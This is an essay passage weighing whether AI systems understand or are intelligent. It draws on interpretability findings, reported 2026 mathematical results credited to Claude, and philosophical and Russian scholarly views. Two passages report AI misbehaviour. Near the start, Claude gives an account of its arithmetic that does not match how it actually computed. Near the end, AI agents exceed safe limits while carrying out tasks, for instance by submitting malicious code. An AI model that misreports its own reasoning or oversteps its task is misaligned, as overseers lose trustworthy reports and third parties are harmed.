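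Claude mixed memory and calculation even more closely when it added 36 and 59. One path estimated the size of the sum. Another worked as a small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it had done the sum, Claude described the school method of carrying the one, so its explanation was not a reliable guide to what it had done.

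Lindsey and colleagues' method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The second network only approximates the original and misses part of its activity, and the method does not explain what determines which earlier words the model uses. The Dallas experiment is good evidence of how the model reached that answer, because the researchers changed an intermediate step and saw the predicted effect. It does not show that the model works this way on most questions.

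### Problems whose answers nobody had stored

Unsolved problems in mathematics are a stricter test than ordinary exam questions because they have no published solutions to copy, while the answers to exam questions may have been in the training data. A computer can also check a proof step by step, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

One such problem is 3SUM, which is to determine whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps. Another is all-pairs shortest paths, which is to find the shortest route between every two points in a network. The standard methods take about n³ steps. Computer scientists had tried for decades to lower either exponent. Many came to assume that nobody could, and they used the two assumptions to argue that numerous other problems were also hard.

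The computer scientist Bill Gasarch described that consensus in a blog post he wrote around 2024, calling both conjectures widely believed and saying he believed them himself. He did not publish it until November 2026, in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), after both had been shown to be false.

In *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026) gave algorithms that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. They write that Claude discovered the algorithm that refutes the 3SUM and APSP hypotheses, and that they then simplified, strengthened and extended it. Claude also verified the main results in Lean, a program that checks proofs.

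For a list of a million numbers, the lower exponent would save about 1 percent of the steps, and the new method's enormous fixed overhead would far outweigh that saving. The result is of theoretical interest because it shows that the exponents can be lowered.

The algorithm relies on earlier work that turns both problems into multiplying two tables of numbers. The first is tall and thin, with N rows and D columns, and the second has D rows and N columns. The task is to compute only some of the N² entries in the result. For N²/√D entries, computing each separately takes about N²√D steps, and computing the whole table takes about N². The new algorithm takes about N²/D^0.063, less than one step per entry of the full table.

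The new algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which breaks a large multiplication into a branching tree of smaller ones. It follows a branch only if one of the needed entries depends on it. Coppersmith's method uses an algebraic identity due to Arnold Schönhage that lets many entries share the same small multiplications. Without that sharing, skipping the other branches would save little.

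All of these ingredients were in the literature, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Memory of published work therefore probably helped Claude a great deal, as it would help any mathematician. But no published paper contained the finished algorithm, and a program that repeated what experts had written would have answered that such an algorithm was unlikely to exist.

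The same month, *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) refuted a third assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, with an algorithm that an internal Claude model had discovered. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true or false for n variables satisfies a list of short conditions, and the hypothesis held that the time needed must grow exponentially with n. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

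### The reply open to Kaplan

Kaplan could accept all of this and still compare AI to a calculator. A pocket calculator also gives answers that nobody has stored, since it can multiply two numbers that no one has multiplied before. New results rule out the claim that machines only look things up, but they are compatible with the claim that machines only compute. The comparison is strained, though, because a calculator carries out a method that an engineer built into it, and nobody already had the method for 3SUM.

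Kaplan could also point to the human contribution. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* (2026) that the proof required months of guidance from an exceptional mathematician, and that current AI could not have produced it alone. This is a fair description of a collaboration, but it applies less well to 3SUM, where Alman and Vassilevska Williams credit Claude with the decisive algorithm and themselves with much of the explanation.

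Kaplan's best support may be that the Riemann proof still needs explaining. It runs to about 17 million lines of computer code. In the blog post *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can reconstruct the ideas for themselves, which may take years. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein has begun a readable account with the help of several AI systems. His draft of 22 November, described in his *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), still rested on thirteen statements that it did not fully prove. Kaplan could say that people still have to supply the understanding, even though the machine's derivation is correct.

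That reply no longer rests on Kaplan's original evidence. In 2017 he concluded that the programs had no intelligence because they found their moves by peeking at old games, which does not describe how Claude found the 3SUM algorithm. That leaves his 2021 view that natural intelligence involves a subjective picture of reality, and a proof gives no direct evidence of whether Claude has one.

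## What researchers say about understanding in AI systems

Kaplan's statements from 2017 and 2021 suggest an argument that AI is not intelligent, though he never set it out formally. The argument is that intelligence is what the human brain does, and artificial neural networks work differently from the brain, so they are not intelligent.

The phrase "what the brain does" is ambiguous. If it refers to the brain's achievements, such as recognizing a face or planning a journey, the conclusion does not follow, because a different mechanism might achieve the same things. If it refers to the way the brain achieves them, the conclusion follows, but only because the opening statement already excludes every machine that works differently. The opening statement is then a definition, which no experiment can confirm or refute.

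### Definitions of intelligence

Kaplan came closest to stating such a definition in his 2021 abstract, whose awkward English version describes the brain as a "generic" object for "determining" intelligent systems, including artificial ones. He did not say how closely a system must resemble the brain to count as intelligent.

In his essay *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, John McCarthy defined intelligence in terms of achieving goals, without reference to the brain. ITMO News quotes this definition in its report of the 2017 lecture. McCarthy also wrote that AI researchers need not limit themselves to methods found in living things. By his standard, a chess program has a narrow kind of intelligence regardless of how it finds its moves.

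A definition of intelligence based on the human brain is also hard to apply to other animals. Crows make tools, although their brains lack the six-layered cortex of mammals. Kaplan could answer that crows and people both have nerve cells and synapses, but he would then have to say which shared features matter, and he says that nobody knows this.

Definitions based on performance have a different weakness, because a program can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022), in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, describe a test that presents a short argument, for example that felons should be allowed to vote because a person who stole a car at 17 should not lose full citizenship for life. The program must choose which statement fits the argument, that grand theft auto is a felony or that it is not. A language model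 called BERT did nearly as well as people. Researchers then discovered that words such as "not" helped predict the right answer. When they removed this clue, BERT did little better than chance.

Kaplan similarly complains that game programs "peek" at old games. This is a reasonable worry about any test, but the remedy is a better test, such as a problem that nobody has solved.

### What follows if the brain's mechanisms are unknown

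Other scientists share Kaplan's view that the brain's most essential mechanisms remain undiscovered. The Russian neuroscientist Konstantin Anokhin holds that engineers cannot build brain-like AI without a theory of how the nervous system produces mind and consciousness, as Dubrovsky (2022) reports in *Значение нейронаучных исследований сознания для разработки общего искусственного интеллекта* ("The importance of neuroscientific research on consciousness for developing general AI"). Dubrovsky also describes a dispute over which part of the cortex produces conscious experience. Some researchers point to the sensory areas toward the back, others give the frontal areas a larger role, and much of the evidence conflicts.

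This is a good reason to doubt anyone who claims to have copied the brain, but it gives little reason to be confident that machines lack whatever makes the brain intelligent. A researcher can't show that a machine lacks a mechanism without knowing what the mechanism is, or at least having a reliable sign of it. Kaplan's abstract is consistent with this limit. It calls the attempt to build brain-like systems by analogy "problematic" but does not say that existing systems have no intelligence, a claim he made outright in 2017.

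People can sometimes be sure that a thing lacks an ability without knowing how the ability works. They knew that stones do not digest food long before anyone understood digestion, because stones do nothing that resembles it. Kaplan could deny that a pocket calculator is intelligent in the same way, by judging its performance. Judging by performance no longer gives such an easy answer now that a language model has found an algorithm that specialists had sought for decades.

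### Functional understanding and subjective experience

"Understanding" can mean functional understanding, the ability to use information correctly in new situations. It can also imply subjective experience, or what it is like to perceive or think something. Mitchell and Krakauer illustrate the difference with the word "tickle", which a language model can use although it has never felt a tickle.

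Kaplan's 2017 remarks concern function, namely how programs choose their moves and whether machines can anticipate words from their meanings. His 2021 phrase "subjective representation of reality" most naturally refers to experience, but it could also mean a picture of the world from one individual's position, which a machine might have without feeling anything. An earlier article, whose title translates as "We are more than our brain: in search of the subjective origin", suggests that he was interested in experience itself. Chernigovskaya (2021) cites it in *Еще раз о мозге и семиозисе* ("More on brain and semiosis") among differing views on whether scientific methods can explain the relation between mind and body.

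The philosopher Igor Mikhailov, of the Institute of Philosophy in Moscow, argues that thought does not require consciousness. In *Мыслят ли большие языковые модели?* ("Do large language models think?"), Mikhailov (2026) begins with a 1712 letter in which Gottfried Leibniz called music a hidden exercise in arithmetic by a mind unaware that it is counting. If people do much of their thinking without noticing it, looking inward is an unreliable way to find out what thinking is.

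Leibniz imagined a brain as large as a mill. A visitor could walk around inside and watch every part move without finding anything that explained perception. Mikhailov takes this to mean that an outside observer cannot see experience in a mechanism. If he is right, no one can determine whether a machine has experience from the number of synapses in a brain or the pattern of weights in a network.

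However, Mikhailov's argument does not show that a system with no consciousness can think. Its example, a listener doing arithmetic unconsciously, shows only that a conscious being can do some of its thinking without awareness.

### The dispute among AI researchers

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on artificial neural networks, holds that language models do understand. On *60 Minutes* in October 2023, he argued that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word accurately. Mikhailov cites Hinton's February 2025 keynote, *What Is Understanding?*, for an account of how a network represents meaning. The network turns each word into a long list of numbers, which gives the word a position in a space with many dimensions. Training moves words with related meanings close together, so the meaning of "apple" depends on its position relative to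 "fruit", "garden", "bite" and every other word.

Hinton's argument from prediction is too strong as a general rule, because BERT chose correct answers with the help of a single word. It is more convincing when there is no such clue, as when the next line is a step in a new proof.

The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020) that a model trained only on text cannot learn meaning. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. The model cannot learn this relation because its training data contains the expressions but not the things they are about.

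Bender and Koller imagine two people, stranded on separate islands, who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable and learns which messages tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and answers in place of one of the people. The octopus handles small talk well, but when the other person is facing an angry bear and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, it cannot help because it has never encountered a stick or a bear.

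The octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment has read only two people's messages, whereas language models learn from the writing of millions. That writing includes plenty of advice about bears, so a current model would probably give a usable answer to the islander's question about fending one off. Bender and Koller could reply that the model is still only arranging words that meant something to the people who wrote them. But if no answer could count as evidence of meaning, their argument, like Kaplan's, rests on a definition. They also limited their argument to systems trained on form alone and allowed that other kinds of data might supply some meaning. Leading models now train on images as well as text, and many of them write programs, run them and read the results.

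John Searle's older Chinese room argument raises a similar problem. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for answering Chinese messages. His answers are fluent, but he understands none of them. Mikhailov accepts this but objects that the man is only one part of the system. A single nerve cell does not understand Chinese either, yet a person made of such cells may. Searle had already answered this objection when he published the argument in 1980. He replied that the man could memorize all the rules and work outdoors, and would then be the whole system but still not understand Chinese. Even if Mikhailov is right, he has only removed an objection to machine understanding. Whether a particular model has functional understanding depends on how it handles new situations.

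Yann LeCun argues that systems trained only on text lack a model of the physical world, which people acquire largely by seeing and acting. In a 2022 essay for *Noema* with the philosopher Jacob Browning, he wrote that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence", as Mitchell and Krakauer quote it. In November 2025 he announced that he was leaving Meta, where he had been chief AI scientist, to start a company that would build systems with such a model. He shares Kaplan's low opinion of today's programs but expects a different kind of machine to overcome their limits.

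Mitchell and Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, take a middle position. They say human understanding is based on concepts, which they define as internal models of things, events and oneself, connected by knowledge of what causes what. These models let a person learn from little data, imagine what would have happened otherwise and explain a conclusion to someone else. In 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer wrote that AI systems lacked these abilities, apart from "limited sparks" in the largest ones. That judgment is now out of date, at least for mathematics, where AI systems have found and checked new proofs.

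They also ask whether a huge store of statistical correlations might eventually do everything that human concepts do, and whether people should then call it a new form of understanding. They compare this with quantum mechanics, which critics have long said offers an effective way to calculate without conceptual understanding. The comparison is useful for judging Kaplan's calculator remark because physicists rely on quantum mechanics even while they argue about what it means.

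Kaplan measured machines against natural intelligence, and he relied on Terrence Sejnowski's work when he said that synapses have 26 levels. But Sejnowski questions whether natural intelligence is the right measure. Mitchell and Krakauer quote him as saying that language models are clearly not human, but that researchers' disagreement about them suggests "our old ideas based on natural intelligence are inadequate".

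A 2022 survey cited by Mitchell and Krakauer asked active researchers in natural-language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language, whether some model trained only on text, given enough data and computing power, "could understand natural language in some non-trivial sense". Of the 480 people who answered, 51 percent agreed and 49 percent disagreed.

The question was about what is possible in principle, so the result does not mean that half of these researchers thought the models of 2022 understood language. The researchers also answered before OpenAI released ChatGPT. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) described Bender and Koller as completely dismissive of understanding in language models and most other researchers as skeptical to varying degrees.

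More evidence about the models may not end the dispute, because the two sides use different standards for understanding. According to *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a language model may meet one standard but fail another that requires satisfactory internal models of the world.

### Russian scholars on brains and machines

Many Russian scholars who have written on the subject share Kaplan's view that artificial networks are not brains, but they disagree about what follows from it. Alexander Kugaevskikh heads a master's program in AI systems at ITMO University, whose news service reported Kaplan's lecture. He told the Russian state outlet RT that the networks behind AI's current successes have little in common with the brain, despite their name (*Учёный Кугаевских: нейросети имеют мало общего с мозгом*, 2026). He added that some engineers try to copy biological brains, but their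 systems are not widely used.

Eleven days later, on 30 September, Kugaevskikh said that the technology had nevertheless come to fit the term "general artificial intelligence". In the same RT interview, *Доцент ИТМО Кугаевских: в будущем ИИ может превзойти человека* (2026), he said that models still make things up, struggle with critical thinking and have no self-awareness. These are brief opinions in news items, without supporting evidence, but they show that an AI specialist can accept Kaplan's contrast with the brain, and even deny that machines are conscious, without concluding that machines are unintelligent.

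Dubrovsky, the philosopher who responded to Kaplan's 2012 talk, thought engineers would need much more help from neuroscience. He argued that a breakthrough to general AI requires research on consciousness, which Alan Turing's approach had set aside. Mirror neurons, for example, are active both when an animal performs an action and when it watches another do the same. Dubrovsky suggested that a similar link between seeing and doing could help robots learn by imitation.

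He was also more optimistic than Kaplan about reading the brain's codes. In his view, an experience is information and the matching brain process carries it, so researchers can work out how the process encodes the experience. He cited a 2020 experiment that turned signals from about 250 points on the cortex into text with an average word error rate of no more than 3 percent. But the text came from a set of only 30 to 50 sentences, and decoding those is far easier than reading free thought.

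Dubrovsky submitted his article in May 2021. If Kugaevskikh is right that general AI has arrived, engineers built it without the neuroscience that Dubrovsky considered necessary. That would not make the machines conscious, and researchers may still need to study consciousness to find out whether any machine has it.

Chernigovskaya, a neurolinguist at St. Petersburg State University, thinks the brain's main work is producing meaning. She argues that natural science cannot find meanings with its "microscopes and telescopes", because they arise in dialogue between people who share enough culture to understand each other. She writes that a program may soon compose or paint better than any human, but only if one reduces art to technique and leaves out the person.

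Yet the game programs that Kaplan called assistants impressed Chernigovskaya. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also plays chess, beat the chess program Stockfish while examining 80,000 positions per second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. She called this a cognitively new space and wondered whether neuroscientists look in the brain only for what they already know about.

Mikhailov gives the most detailed comparison, finding that brains and language models differ in how they use energy, compute, represent meaning and exist in time. For example, the brain learns through local corrections, while the program that trains an artificial network sends the error back through all the network's layers. A person connects the word "apple" with a taste and a weight in the hand, but a model trained on text can connect it only with other words. He also attributes models' confident false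 statements to their inability to check their words against the world. He acknowledges that a system can do some of this checking if it acts and observes the results, so the difference is smaller for current AI agents.

Mikhailov also warns against deciding too quickly what a mechanism cannot do. In the 1950s, Noam Chomsky argued that statistical methods could not explain why "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical and the same words in a jumbled order are not, since neither appears in ordinary texts. The statistical models of the time used only the last few words, so they could not connect a verb to its subject when a long clause separated them. Modern language models use all the earlier words in the available text and produce complex nested sentences. Chomsky's prediction about machines was wrong, though he may still be right about how people know grammar.

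The weakest part of Mikhailov's paper is its conclusion that brains and language models are two versions of one process, the gradual reduction of uncertainty. He describes the brain as constantly comparing its predictions with what its senses report, and says that a language model does essentially the same when it weighs earlier words by relevance. A language model does compare predictions with outcomes during training, but weighing words does not involve that comparison. Few people would call a weather program intelligent, yet one that corrects its forecast with each new measurement would fit his description of the brain better than a language model weighing words does.

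### What follows for safety

Kaplan is not known to have said whether AI is dangerous. After his remarks on game programs, an ITMO News article cites a forecast that automation will replace 15 to 40 percent of the population within 20 years and quotes Elon Musk's warning that AI is "potentially more dangerous than nukes", but neither comes from Kaplan. The article then includes Kaplan's comments on Musk's plan to connect brains to computers, but they are about engineering problems such as how to attach the electrodes.

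Even if Kaplan is right and an AI system has no more wishes of its own than a calculator, it can still do harm, because harm depends on what the system does and what people have connected it to. For example, an AI agent with internet access might submit malicious code to a stranger's software project while carrying out a task. The project's maintainer faces the same code whether or not the agent understands what it has done or has any subjective experience.

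Kugaevskikh's own statements on this point are not fully consistent. In September 2026, he said of recent hacking cases that AI agents had been carrying out tasks set by people but had gone beyond safe limits. In RT's *Эксперт Кугаевских: ИИ работает по принципу «вижу цель, не вижу препятствий»* (2026), he described them as seeing the goal and not the obstacles. He told RT on 1 December that fears of losing control were completely unfounded because AI does not set its own goals (*Эксперт Кугаевских: нейросети останутся под контролем человека*, 2026). His September remark is the better guide, since an agent can do damage while pursuing a goal that a person gave it.

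Doubts about machine understanding are, if anything, a reason for more caution. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that people need to know how well AI systems understand the world before trusting them to drive cars or diagnose diseases. A system that relies on shortcuts, as BERT did, may work well until the shortcut disappears. Kaplan hoped that machines would do some of the human brain's work, but Kugaevskikh warns that people who hand over too many decisions may lose the skills they need to take back control in a crisis.
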